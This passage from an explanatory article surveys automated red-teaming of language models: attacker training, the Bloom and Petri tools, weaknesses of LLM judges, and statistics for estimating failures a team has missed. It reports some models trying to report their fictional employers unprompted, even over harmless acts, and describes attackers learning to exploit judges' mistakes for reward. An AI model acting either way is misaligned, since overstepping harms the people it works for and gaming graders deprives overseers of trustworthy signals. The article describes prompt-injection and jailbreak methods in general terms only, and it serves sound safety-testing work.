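- Novelty counts only on later attempts. It equals 1 minus the similarity to whichever earlier attempt is most similar.
- Brevity discourages padding, since an attacker can look more varied by adding irrelevant text.

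Suppose a new attempt has similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to the three before it. Its novelty is 0.1, because it nearly copies one of them. Using the average similarity would have given a novelty of 0.53 and partly hidden the copying.

Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical opinion piece, so they tried a version in which novelty depended only on style. This version estimated which parts of the attacks' embeddings reflected the goals and removed those parts before comparing the attacks.

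### High success, but on the wrong goals

In the main experiment, attackers tried to get harmful replies from GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The experiment used OpenAI's general content filter to determine whether each attack succeeded. The diversity score is based on how similar the attacks' embeddings are, and a higher score means more variety. The figures are averages of three training runs, except those for prompting alone.

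| Method | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Training for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Success plus an earlier novelty reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Goals first | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Goals first, with repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| The same, with novelty in style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

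The goals-first attackers produced much more varied attacks than attackers trained only for success, and were nearly as successful. Prompting produced the most varied attacks, but hardly any of them worked. The earlier novelty reward, which penalises attacks that resemble recent ones, gave very uneven results across runs. Its attacks also looked fairly uniform to the researchers who read them, despite the higher diversity score.

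However, the success rates in the table count any harmful reply, even one unrelated to the assigned goal. Judged by the goals' own criteria, the goals-first attackers succeeded only 15% of the time, and 3% with repeated attempts, while the attackers trained for success alone scored 0%.

A refund team could easily misread such a result. Suppose it lists 20 goals and its attacker makes one attack for each. Eighteen attacks get an improper refund, a 90% success rate. But fifteen of those get the same refund to a gift card, and only three cause the failure they were meant to cause. The team might believe it had tested late refunds, double refunds and stolen addresses, when it had mostly tested refunds to gift cards.

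The attackers could ignore their goals because the reward averaged two scores, one from the general filter and one from the goal's criterion. Suppose an attacker finds an attack that always triggers the filter but never meets the criterion. Repeating that attack earns 0.5 every time. If attacks that pursue the assigned goal trigger the filter and meet the criterion 40% of the time, and otherwise earn nothing, they average only 0.4. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward by ignoring the goal.

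Multiplying the two scores would reduce the first figure to 0 and leave the second at 0.4. Beutel and colleagues mention this option, and Wang and colleagues' later system multiplies its scores in a similar way. But an attacker that rarely satisfies both judges would receive almost no reward at first, so it would have little to learn from.

The drop from 15% to 3% with repeated attempts may have a related cause. Only the first attempt earns a reward for staying close to the example, and later attempts earn one for being different. Some of the extra diversity may therefore have come from attacks that matched their goals less closely.

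### Which change added the variety?

Even the attackers trained only for success seem to have had goals in their prompts, since the researchers could score them against assigned goals. If so, giving an attacker a varied list of goals is not enough to keep its attacks varied, and the reward must also encourage it to use the list.

To test which part of the reward mattered, Beutel and colleagues trained attackers with some parts left out. Attackers rewarded for meeting the goal's criterion, but not for closeness to the example, gave results fairly similar to those trained for success alone. Rewarding closeness to the example increased diversity much more. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they trained only one attacker for each version, and their results often varied between runs.

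If the result holds, most of the variety came from keeping the attacker near a set of early drafts. A model wrote those drafts before any attack was tested, so the judge could not have narrowed their range. This gives some support to generating ideas first, if something preserves them later, but it does not support postponing judgment.

A second experiment used indirect prompt injection, with goals such as getting the target to add a link, repeat a phrase or answer an unrelated question. A general filter could not detect whether such attacks had succeeded, because one user may want a link that is irrelevant to another. The goal's criterion was therefore the only measure of success, so the attackers gained nothing by ignoring it.

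This time, goals-first attackers achieved the assigned goal in 32% of attacks, or 42% with repeated attempts, compared with 2% for prompting alone. Their diversity scores were 0.21 and 0.20, respectively, close to the 0.23 for prompting. Attackers can evidently learn to pursue a varied list of goals when only those goals earn a reward. But the experiment couldn't include attackers trained for success alone, so it doesn't show how much the list widened the search.

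The test's 1,102 goals also fell into only about six types. For example, getting the target to name Australia's capital and getting it to name France's are two goals, but both reveal the same failure mode, in which the target follows instructions from a web page or tool.

### Attackers that can take on new goals

A list of goals goes out of date when a developer gives its assistant a new tool. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes a design from NVIDIA that accepts any goal in ordinary language. A large model first writes 100 specific examples of the goal, 20 ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. If the goal involves late refunds, an example might be a jacket bought in March, and a disguise might be posing as a shop employee. Combining the examples and disguises gives up to 2,000 prompts per goal.

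The researchers trained a small attacker model, Qwen3-8B, mostly on goals that involved offensive language, such as insults and threats. They then tested it on unfamiliar goals, mostly involving code, such as malware or programs that rely on nonexistent software packages. Training raised the success rate from 34% to 85% on the familiar goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the unfamiliar ones. An attacker trained against a different target reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals.

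The untrained model's setup is the closest of these to a two-phase design, because it wrote attacks from a list of ideas another model had prepared and learned nothing from the verdicts. Its successful attacks were slightly more varied than the trained model's, but the trained model had more of them, about two and a half times as many on familiar goals. These results don't show which model found more kinds of failure. The paper uses embeddings to measure diversity within each goal, and the trained model's extra successes gave it more chances to include something unusual.

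The researchers rewarded the attacker for writing attacks unlike the untrained model's. This diversity reward helped in one setting but made training collapse in another. Beutel and colleagues had done nearly the opposite, rewarding attackers for staying close to early drafts. Each approach can work, but the collapse suggests that pushing attackers away from the drafts is riskier.

Goals can also change when a model expands them into prompts. For some unfamiliar goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker succeeded. One was to make the target leak personal data through an image's web address. The expanded prompts did not make clear that the target had to produce an image, but the judge checked for one, so it recorded every attempt as a failure. A red team that saw only the zero success rate might conclude that the target was safe. The team should therefore compare the expanded prompts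 with the original goal before the attacks begin.

OpenAI's later attacker, GPT-Red, also receives a goal before each attack, such as leaking private data, running untrusted code or deleting files. When training it on indirect prompt injection, Wallace and colleagues rewarded it only for achieving that goal within the rules, which removes the incentive that led the earlier attackers astray.

In one test, GPT-Red received ten unfamiliar data-theft tasks. It could choose which to attack next and apply what it had learned from one to another. It did about as well on the easy tasks as GPT-5.5, the model it started from, but it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. A team can therefore write its goals in advance without fixing the order in which it attacks them. For example, a tester who discovers that a refund assistant never checks identities could go straight to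 the goals that this flaw makes easier to reach.

### Starting from a list of risks

A published classification of risks can also supply the goals. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with only the names of 314 risk categories from a classification called AIR. One component breaks each category into parts and settings. For hate speech, these might include coded language in social media posts or news commentary. Another component writes test cases, and a third chooses attack methods using a record of what has worked before. A shop could do something similar with each clause of its refund policy.

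The researchers compared the system with AIR-Bench, a set of test prompts that people had prepared for the same categories. Against one version of Meta's Llama 3, the success rate was 21% for the human prompts and 90% for the system. But the system could revise its test cases after seeing the target's replies, while the human prompts stayed fixed, so the gap is little evidence of which started with better ideas. The comparison also can't show whether a long list of categories helps, because both covered the same list.

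*AutoRedTeamer* reports that the system's test cases were about as diverse as the human ones. The evidence is a plot of embeddings for three groups of risks chosen at random from 43, and the paper gives no diversity score for them. The researchers also gave the same starting prompts to PAIR, an earlier method that repeatedly refines a prompt. PAIR's final attacks were less spread out in the plot, so refinement can evidently reduce the variety present at the start.

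The system does not fully separate generating test cases from judging them either. When a test case keeps failing, the system may write a replacement modelled on cases that have succeeded. Another component checks that test cases still fit the original risk, so any loss of variety would probably affect how the system attacks more than which risks it tries.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to widen the range of methods. Their system reads recent research papers, picks out promising attacks and writes code to carry them out. It began with four human-designed methods and added eight. On a standard list of harmful requests, it succeeded against a larger Llama model 75% of the time with only the human-designed methods, 78% with only its own, and 82% with both.

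Before adding a new method to the collection, the system tries it on a small set of requests and revises it if it succeeds less than 30% of the time. This saves effort, though it could exclude a method that rarely works but exposes something unusual when it does. A team looking for rare failures might keep such methods and use them less often.

### Many scenarios for one behaviour

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, separates its stages more clearly. It first writes scenarios based on a researcher's description of a behaviour, such as a model favouring itself when it compares products, and then runs and scores them. Each scenario includes the situation, the imagined user and an example of how the behaviour might appear.

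Bloom does not search for new failure modes, because the researcher has already named the behaviour. If asked to test late refunds, it could write a hundred scenarios with different customers, products and excuses, but nothing in the request would lead it to suggest testing for double refunds.

Users can set how varied the scenarios are. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. Users can therefore use the same number of tests to cover more situations or to examine fewer in more detail.

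#### Who writes the scenarios

Gupta and colleagues tested how much the choice of model affects the ideas. They had each of four models write 100 questions for measuring political bias. The topics were similar, but the questions were not:

| Model writing the questions | Favoured type of question | Political leaning of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Asking for opinions | Used as the baseline |
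| Grok 4 | Asking for opinions | More with a strong Democratic slant than the other models |
| GPT-5 | Policy | Almost all neutral |
| Kimi K2 | Policy | More with a strong conservative slant |

A target that shows bias only when a question is slanted would look fairer in a test written by GPT-5 than in one written by Grok 4. A team could reduce this risk by pooling questions from several models, but pooling would not fill a gap that the models share. The researchers sorted the questions into opinion, policy and cultural ones, and none of their setups produced many cultural questions. A person checking the list against those three types would easily notice the gap.

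Examples also influence the model's ideas. When the researchers showed the model two politically slanted questions, its own questions became more slanted. In tests of whether models favour themselves, a model followed the familiar format when given examples and came up with a different but valid kind of scenario without them. The familiar format produced self-favouring more reliably. A team with the budget for both could write one set of scenarios with examples and another without.

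#### How well the scenarios work

To check Bloom's measurements, Gupta and colleagues created ten altered models by instructing normal ones to behave oddly, for example by flattering users or becoming more cheerful as a conversation went on. In nine cases, Bloom detected the behaviour significantly more often in the altered model than in the normal one. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model did about as often.

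This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a known behaviour, but it doesn't test whether Bloom can discover an unknown one, because Bloom worked from the same descriptions that the researchers had used to instruct the altered models. A harder test would be to hide the descriptions and see whether Bloom could work out what was odd about each model.

Good scenarios can also fail because of the way a model carries them out. The researchers had four models use the same scenarios in conversations with the targets. With most of these models, the increasingly cheerful target's score differed from the normal target's by about six points on a ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 the difference was only about one point. GPT-5 seemed better at simulating technical settings, such as coding tasks. Because Bloom keeps its stages apart, the researchers could hold the scenarios constant and trace the difference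 to the conversations, which is a practical reason to separate the stages even if doing so finds no additional failures.

They also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some nearly always produced the behaviour and some almost never did, but results for those in between varied widely between runs. A team that drops a scenario after one unsuccessful attempt may therefore miss a real failure.

### Changing course during the test

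Anthropic had released another tool, Petri, in October 2025 for broader searches. People write seeds, which are short descriptions of situations to explore. A model called the auditor then plans a test, plays the user, invents the results of any tools the target uses, and changes its approach as the target responds. Another model scores the finished conversation for many kinds of behaviour, so it can flag a problem that the seed's writer was not looking for.

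The auditor can also go back to an earlier point and try something else. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor remembers all of the abandoned conversation, but the target remembers none of it. Suppose the refund assistant refuses a customer who mentions that an order is three months old. The auditor can go back to just before that message and leave out the order's age. If the refund goes through, the assistant had been relying on the customer to report it.

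A failed attempt thus informs the next one. A team that wrote all its messages in advance would have needed to think of both versions. The original Bloom had no such feature because it was meant to measure how often a behaviour occurs across many scenarios, and steering each conversation towards a failure would have distorted the count.

In Petri's first large trial, which used 111 seeds on 14 models, several models tried to report wrongdoing at the fictional companies where they worked. Anthropic had seen this behaviour before, but the new cases led to a narrower study that changed one feature of the situation at a time. Models sometimes tried to report their employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

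The seeds come from a process much like a two-phase design. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says its researchers spend most of their time listing a wide range of possible behaviours and situations, which need not be plausible at first. They then write rough seeds for the promising ideas, remove any that seem redundant, unclear or uninformative, and try the rest on a few models. They sometimes include older models, which misbehave more readily and can show whether a seed works at all.

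Some of that filtering happens before any test, so people have to guess which ideas are promising. The brainstorming experiments suggest that these guesses are often poor. Testing more of the rough seeds on an inexpensive model would reduce the need to guess.

The same update added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic argues that a larger and more varied collection improves the chances of finding unseen failure modes. That is plausible, and the company had said that the first 111 seeds were too few to explore many unusual cases. But the announcement gives average scores for the full collection, not how many failure modes only the new seeds exposed. That number would show directly whether the new seeds had widened the search.

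Anthropic has combined the two tools in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model first writes scenarios from a description of a behaviour, and Petri's auditor then explores them. The auditor can still adapt to what the target does.

Someone still has to choose the behaviour, either by describing it or by picking one of the more than 20 that come with the tool. If nobody at the shop thinks of double refunds, the combined tool will find one only if it comes up in a conversation about something else.

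## What does the judging stage lose?

A judge can only accept or reject what a red team has produced. If the refund testers never try for a double refund, no judge can add it to their list. So a wider range of failure modes has to come from generation, and the judging stage determines how much of it is kept.

### Why rare failure modes disappear first

Suppose a judge recognises each real failure with probability 0.8, and its mistakes are independent of each other. A failure mode that appears in m outputs stays on the list if the judge recognises at least one of them:

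probability of survival = 1 − 0.2^m

A failure mode seen once survives with probability 0.8, and one seen five times survives with probability 0.9997.

The same judge therefore loses more failure modes from a broad search than from a narrow one. In the earlier example, Team A had 500 successes in three failure modes and Team B had 40 successes in 20. If Team A saw each of its failure modes at least five times, it would almost certainly keep all three. If Team B saw ten of its failure modes once and the other ten three times, it would keep about 18 on average, and nearly all the ones it lost would be those it saw only once.

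Repetition does not help if the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure. A judge that catches every failure of four kinds and misses every failure of a fifth may also average 80%, but the fifth kind would stay off the list even after a thousand examples.

Judges can have gaps like this. *WAtcher* (2026) tests ten AI models on whether they can tell that a robot's next movement is dangerous. Seven of them missed all seven cases in which a mug would hit a rack. The two that detected the most also flagged 64% to 71% of the safe attempts to hang up a mug. Combining the judges did not solve the problem, since the average of the ten scored 69% across all hazards on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

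Asking one judge several times may not help either. Gupta and colleagues had models score each of 50 transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, so the repeats added little information. GPT-5's scores varied much more.

### Four filters and how to check them

A red team may filter its material when it screens ideas before trying them, judges outputs, removes duplicates, and ranks the remaining failures by severity. Each filter loses different things, so the team needs to check each one separately.

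Screening tends to drop ideas that look implausible or need more work to succeed. People choose among their own ideas little better than chance, and quick trials can also mislead. The most varied attacks in the experiments by Beutel and colleagues succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, so a team that dropped every idea after one failed attempt would have lost nearly all of that variety.

A team can check its screening by trying a random sample of the ideas it rejected. If the refund testers reject 200 ideas, try 40 of them and find two that work, they can estimate that about ten of the 200 would have worked. With such a small sample, the true number could be anywhere from two or three to about thirty.

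The judging stage tends to drop failures that the judge's criteria don't cover and failures that look harmless. To check for these losses, people can label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a sample to estimate a judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs it doesn't flag. The sample has to include outputs the judge didn't flag, because flagged outputs can reveal false alarms but not misses.

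Randomly sampling rejected outputs is a slow way to find missed failures when they are rare. If one in 200 rejected outputs is a real failure, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. A team can save time by starting with outputs on which several judges disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses. The judges disagreed on 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator counted as failures. The team should still sample some outputs that every judge rejected, in case the judges all miss the same kind of failure.

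Removing duplicates tends to drop failures whose attacks look alike, because the tools often compare wording. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that worked across 21 scenarios. A tool that kept only one of these attacks would have erased 20 of those scenarios. To audit this step, the refund team could check a sample of the removed conversations against the payment records to see whether the assistant did the same thing each time.

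Removing duplicates before judging also makes the team more likely to lose a failure mode. If the team judges five examples of a failure mode and then removes duplicates, the failure mode survives with probability 0.9997. If it removes the duplicates first, the judge sees only one example and the probability falls to 0.8. The real difference is probably smaller, because a judge that misreads one output is likely to misread a near-copy.

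Ranking by severity tends to drop mild or partial failures, and the measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the cutoff. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as failures gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Another judge scored from 0 to 10, and its results hardly changed with the cutoff because most of its scores were close to 0 or 10.

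A mild failure can still be worth knowing about. If the refund assistant reveals the largest refund that doesn't need a supervisor's approval, the shop has lost no money, but a dishonest customer now knows how much to ask for. Many examples of one severe failure mode can also push other failures down the list. The team can avoid this by reading the top example of each failure mode before a second example of any. It can also check the cutoff by reading a sample of the examples just below it.

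### Which failures automated judges miss

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. A gap in a popular judge can therefore pass from one study to the next.

The experiment shows how much the choice of judge matters. The 1,040 responses came from two older Llama models under one type of attack. This table compares four of the judges with the human labels.

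| Judge | Real failures missed (of 48) | False alarms | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 31% |
| HarmBench classifier, from a red-teaming benchmark | 21 | 6 | 18% |
| OpenAI's content filter | 35 | 45 | 78% |

Many of the misses involved misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's filter has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to requests for it. With one of the two Llama models, misinformation also accounted for 14 of the HarmBench classifier's 16 misses. A red team that relied on either judge could find many ways to get fake news from a model and report hardly any of them.

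One person labelled all the responses, and Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. The annotator could judge whether a piece of code would work, but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

Judges can do much better when they have specific rules for each case. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) compares GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human experts on 250 tasks in 11 categories, for two AI agents that operate computers. GPT-4o had a description of the harm to look for in each task, and it caught about 98% of unsafe runs. For fraud and forgery, the category closest to the refund example, it caught 87.5% for one agent and 90.9% for the other. It missed only one case per agent in that category, so the lower rates don't show that fraud is harder to judge.

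Without such rules, judges seem less dependable on questions of policy and advice. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, translated responses into five languages and checked whether six judges gave each version the same verdict. When judging whether a response was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.80 for topics such as violence and 0.46 for topics such as financial advice, where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is the level expected by chance. Four of the other five judges also scored lower on the second group. The study had no human labels, so it could not check whether the verdicts were correct.

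The judge can also miss subtle failures. In *CI-Work* (2026), which tests whether workplace assistants misuse sensitive information, the judge disagreed with the human consensus in 43 cases. In 38 of them, people saw that the assistant had used the information and the judge did not. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a check of 270 responses in which a judge missed 26 subtle harms, or about 13% of the roughly 195 real violations implied by its other figures.

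People also disagree about what counts as a failure, which limits how well anyone can measure a judge. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 128 of 160 agent runs, and the judge matched 109 of those 128. The other 32 runs had no agreed verdict to compare with the judge's.

### How a trained attacker finds the judge's mistakes

An attacker trained on a judge's verdicts earns the same reward for fooling the judge as for breaking the target. Suppose one in twenty attempts at a double refund works, and the judge recognises 80% of those successes, for an average reward of 0.04. Another attack gets the assistant to refuse and then explain at length how double refunds happen, and the judge mistakes this for a successful attack 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.3, so training favours it even though it never succeeds.

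A study at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia shows how such mistakes can enter training. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against the safety filters around a financial-services model. They picked out 274 attacks that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had counted as successes even though its written explanations suggested that something else had gone wrong. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that none had achieved its goal.

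The researchers chose suspicious cases, so this result doesn't show how common such errors were. It also doesn't prove that the attacker had learned to cause them, since a judge can make mistakes that nobody is exploiting. A different judge, Jev, rejected 223 of the 274.

Another task had a more obvious loophole. The attacker had to hide a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, from a program that detects such data. It could appear to win by leaving the data out or changing a digit, so the system gave no reward unless the original data was present.

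Liu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on Opus's verdicts, which raised its agreement with Opus from 53% to 92%. But the smaller judge could also have learned Opus's mistakes, so the high agreement is not evidence that either is right.

Even an attack that involves no training can benefit from a judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines a method called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. With so many attempts, even a judge that rarely errs will flag some safe responses as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for these false alarms.

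Many narrow criteria may make a judge harder to exploit. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports little exploitation when each goal had its own set of questions for the judge. In earlier trials with one goal and one automatic detector, the attacks were simpler and the attacker exploited the detector more often. Beutel and colleagues saw informal signs that narrower criteria helped, but they still call the problem unsolved. Scoring the final attacks with a judge that played no part in training is a further safeguard.

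A judge's misses do more harm when its verdicts guide the search for attacks. If the judge never recognises late refunds, an attacker in training gets no reward for causing them and soon stops trying. A two-phase team generates its attacks before the judge sees any results, so it can keep every conversation and judge them all again when it finds out what the judge missed. The trained attacker would have to be retrained.

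### What false alarms cost reviewers

A team could avoid many misses by telling the judge to flag anything doubtful, but people then have to check what it flags. Suppose the refund team has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contain real failures, and each flag takes five minutes to check. A lenient judge catches 95% of the real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, while a strict judge catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

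| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 95 | 80 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 |
| Hours needed to check every flag | 49 | 11 |
| Real failures confirmed per hour | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Real failures confirmed in ten hours | 19 | 74 |

In ten hours, the team confirms almost four times as many real failures with the strict judge as with the lenient one, but in fifty hours it confirms more with the lenient judge.

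Real judges can produce a similar workload. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports an audit of AI agents that remember earlier conversations. When the agents used their memories, the judge missed only two of 177 unsafe responses, but 112 of its 287 flags were wrong. A much larger share of flags were wrong in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where people labelled 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of those flagged responses would confirm fewer than three real failures an hour.

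Some false alarms follow a pattern that a team can screen for. *SARSteer* (2025) compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses. All 43 false alarms were clear refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. A second check for this pattern could remove many such flags before anyone reads them, though the team would need to review a sample of the removed flags for mistakes.

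Other flags are correct but trivial. Wan and colleagues describe a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, noting that it was false. A judge that checks only for refusals counts this as a successful attack, and a reviewer has to read it to find out it doesn't matter.

The refund team could combine two levels of strictness by first checking everything the strict judge flags, which takes 11 hours, and then spending any remaining time on conversations that only the lenient judge flagged. If the team took one of these from each kind of suspected failure, instead of going in order of score, a person would be more likely to see the rare kinds.

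## How can a red team estimate what it has missed?

After judging, the refund team has a list of confirmed failure modes but does not know how many more the assistant has. It can get some idea from how often it saw each one. If it saw every failure mode dozens of times, more attacks of the same sort will probably find little new, but if it saw half of them only once, there are probably more to find.

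### From unseen species to unseen faults

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects, spiders and similar animals from half a hectare of rain forest. They identified 6,144 species and still had to estimate how many they had missed.

The best-known method comes from wartime codebreaking. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work he had done with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* connects the method to their attack on the German navy's Enigma machine.

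*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing. It treats each test input as an animal an ecologist has caught, and what the program does with that input as the animal's species. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide almost all the information about undiscovered species. For a red team, each confirmed failure is an animal and each failure mode is a species.

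### Counting the failures seen once

Suppose the team has n confirmed failures, sorted into modes. Take one failure away and check whether its mode still appears among the others. The mode disappears only if the team saw it exactly once. If f₁ modes appeared exactly once, then f₁ of the n failures would have been new to a team that had already seen all the others. That share estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind:

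missing mass ≈ f₁/n

The calculation really describes a team with n − 1 failures, so on average it is slightly too high, by at most 1/n.

A missing mass of 6% means that about six of the next hundred failures would be of kinds the team has not seen. Those six could all come from one fairly common failure mode or from six very rare ones, so the figure is not the percentage of failure modes the team has missed.

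To estimate how many modes are missing, the team also needs f₂, the number it saw exactly twice. Suppose a search of this length produces each mode λ times on average. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent rare events happen, the numbers of modes seen zero times, once and twice are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second of these and dividing by twice the third gives λ²/λ², or 1, which is the proportion never seen. This leads to the formula:

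unseen modes ≥ f₁²/(2f₂)

Some failure modes are more common than others, which tends to make the formula underestimate the number of unseen modes. Anne Chao, the statistician who published the formula in 1984, therefore treated its result as a lower bound. The estimate from a single sample can still be too high by chance.

One of Böhme's examples shows how well the formula can work. He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on an image-reading library and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. The formula gives about 1,430 unseen paths, for a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the same calculation gives a total of about 5,200. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the 12-hour estimate was about 18% too high and the 24-hour estimate about 4% too low.

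### Why a narrow search can look complete

Suppose two red teams test the refund assistant, and each ends up with 200 confirmed failures.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures | 200 | 200 |
| Failure modes found | 30 | 15 |
| Modes seen once | 12 | 3 |
| Modes seen twice | 6 | 3 |
| Missing mass | 12/200 = 6% | 3/200 = 1.5% |
| Unseen modes (lower bound) | 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 | 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 |
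| Share of modes found, if the bound is exact | 71% | 91% |

Team 2 found half as many failure modes but looks closer to finishing. Each estimate covers only the failures that a team would reach by continuing to search in the same way. If Team 2 tried only gift cards and unverified payment cards, its counts provide no evidence about late refunds or leaked addresses. Böhme applies the same limit to fuzzing, where every statistical claim holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

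The estimates are therefore a poor way to compare teams, but they can help each team decide what to do next. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, gives a formula for the number of new kinds to expect from m more samples, where f₀ is the estimated number of unseen kinds:

new kinds ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

With 200 more failures each, Team 1 could expect seven or eight new modes and Team 2 only one or two. Team 1 therefore has a good reason to continue, while Team 2 would do better to change its approach, perhaps by bringing in new testers or writing new goals. These estimates extend to twice the original sample, and ecologists usually advise against extrapolating further.

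These numbers are also less precise than they look. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the error that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003, which holds whatever the true frequencies are. With 200 failures, the bound guarantees only that the missing mass is within about 36 percentage points of the estimate in at least 95% of samples. The usual normal approximation gives much narrower margins, about five points either side for Team 1 and three for Team 2. Even with those margins, the gap between 6% and 1.5% could be due to chance.

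Mistakes in judging matter even more. If three of Team 1's 12 single sightings were false alarms, the lower bound on unseen modes would fall from 12 to 81/12, or about seven. Mistakenly splitting one failure mode into several raises the bound, because it creates extra single sightings. Ecologists make such mistakes too. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

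### Comparing what separate teams found

A different estimate uses the overlap between teams. Suppose two teams test the same assistant without contact. One finds 30 failure modes, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found half of what the second team found. If it also found half of everything there is to find, the total is 60:

total ≈ 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two lists contain 42 different modes, so about 18 more are on neither list. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture because they use it with animals that they mark, release and catch again. Software researchers have long used it to estimate how many faults remain after separate inspectors have read the same document.

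The method assumes that when one team finds a failure mode, the other is no more or less likely to find it. The answer changes a lot when this is wrong:

| Modes on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 72 |
| 12 | 60 | 18 |
| 20 | 36 | 2 |

Shared habits increase the overlap and so lower the estimate. Two automated teams that use the same model to write their goals will tend to write the same ones, as separate sessions of one model do with product ideas. They might share 20 failure modes and conclude that only two are left, while missing others that neither would ever think of. Different specialisms reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. If one team looks mainly for payment failures and the other for privacy failures, they may share only six, and the estimate doubles to 120 although the assistant has not changed.

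If some failures are easier to find than others, even two teams with nothing in common will overlap enough to make the estimate too low. Suppose the assistant has 60 failure modes, and each team finds each of the 20 easy ones with probability 0.9 and each of the 40 hard ones with probability 0.3. Each team then finds 30 on average, and they share about 20, so the estimate is about 45 (30 × 30 / 20) instead of 60.

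The teams also have to recognise when they have found the same mode, which usability evaluators do badly. If they miss three of the 12 matches because they described the modes differently, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

Overlap between groups' findings can be hard to interpret. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models find software vulnerabilities, notes that three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026. This might mean that few such flaws remained, or only that all three were searching in similar ways. A red team that wants to use overlap should give both groups the same brief but different people and different models, to limit how much specialisms and shared habits distort the result.

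### When the search changes as it goes

All of these estimates assume that the chance of finding each failure mode stays roughly constant during the search. Estimates based on the number of failures seen only once also assume that the failures are independent. Most red teams violate both assumptions because they learn from what they find.

A tester who discovers that the assistant never checks card numbers will probably repeat the attack with other cards, so a failure mode that would have appeared once appears twenty times. This lowers the number of modes seen only once, and therefore the estimated missing mass, although the team has learned nothing about its other blind spots. An attacker trained on success does the same on a larger scale, so its search looks more complete as it narrows.

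A rule against repetition causes the opposite error. If a system discards any attack that resembles an earlier one, nearly every failure mode will appear only once, and the estimated missing mass will be close to 100% even if the system has found everything. The same happens if a team removes duplicates before counting. The team needs to record every confirmed failure and its mode before removing any duplicates.

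Böhme tested the estimates on AFL partly because it adapts by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them further. The estimates were mostly good but missed sudden breakthroughs. Just before the sixth hour of the run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000. AFL then quickly found many more, and the estimated share of paths found dropped steeply. Similarly, a forecast made after ten minutes was that AFL would have reached 71.7% of program statements by minute fifteen, but it had reached 83.3%.

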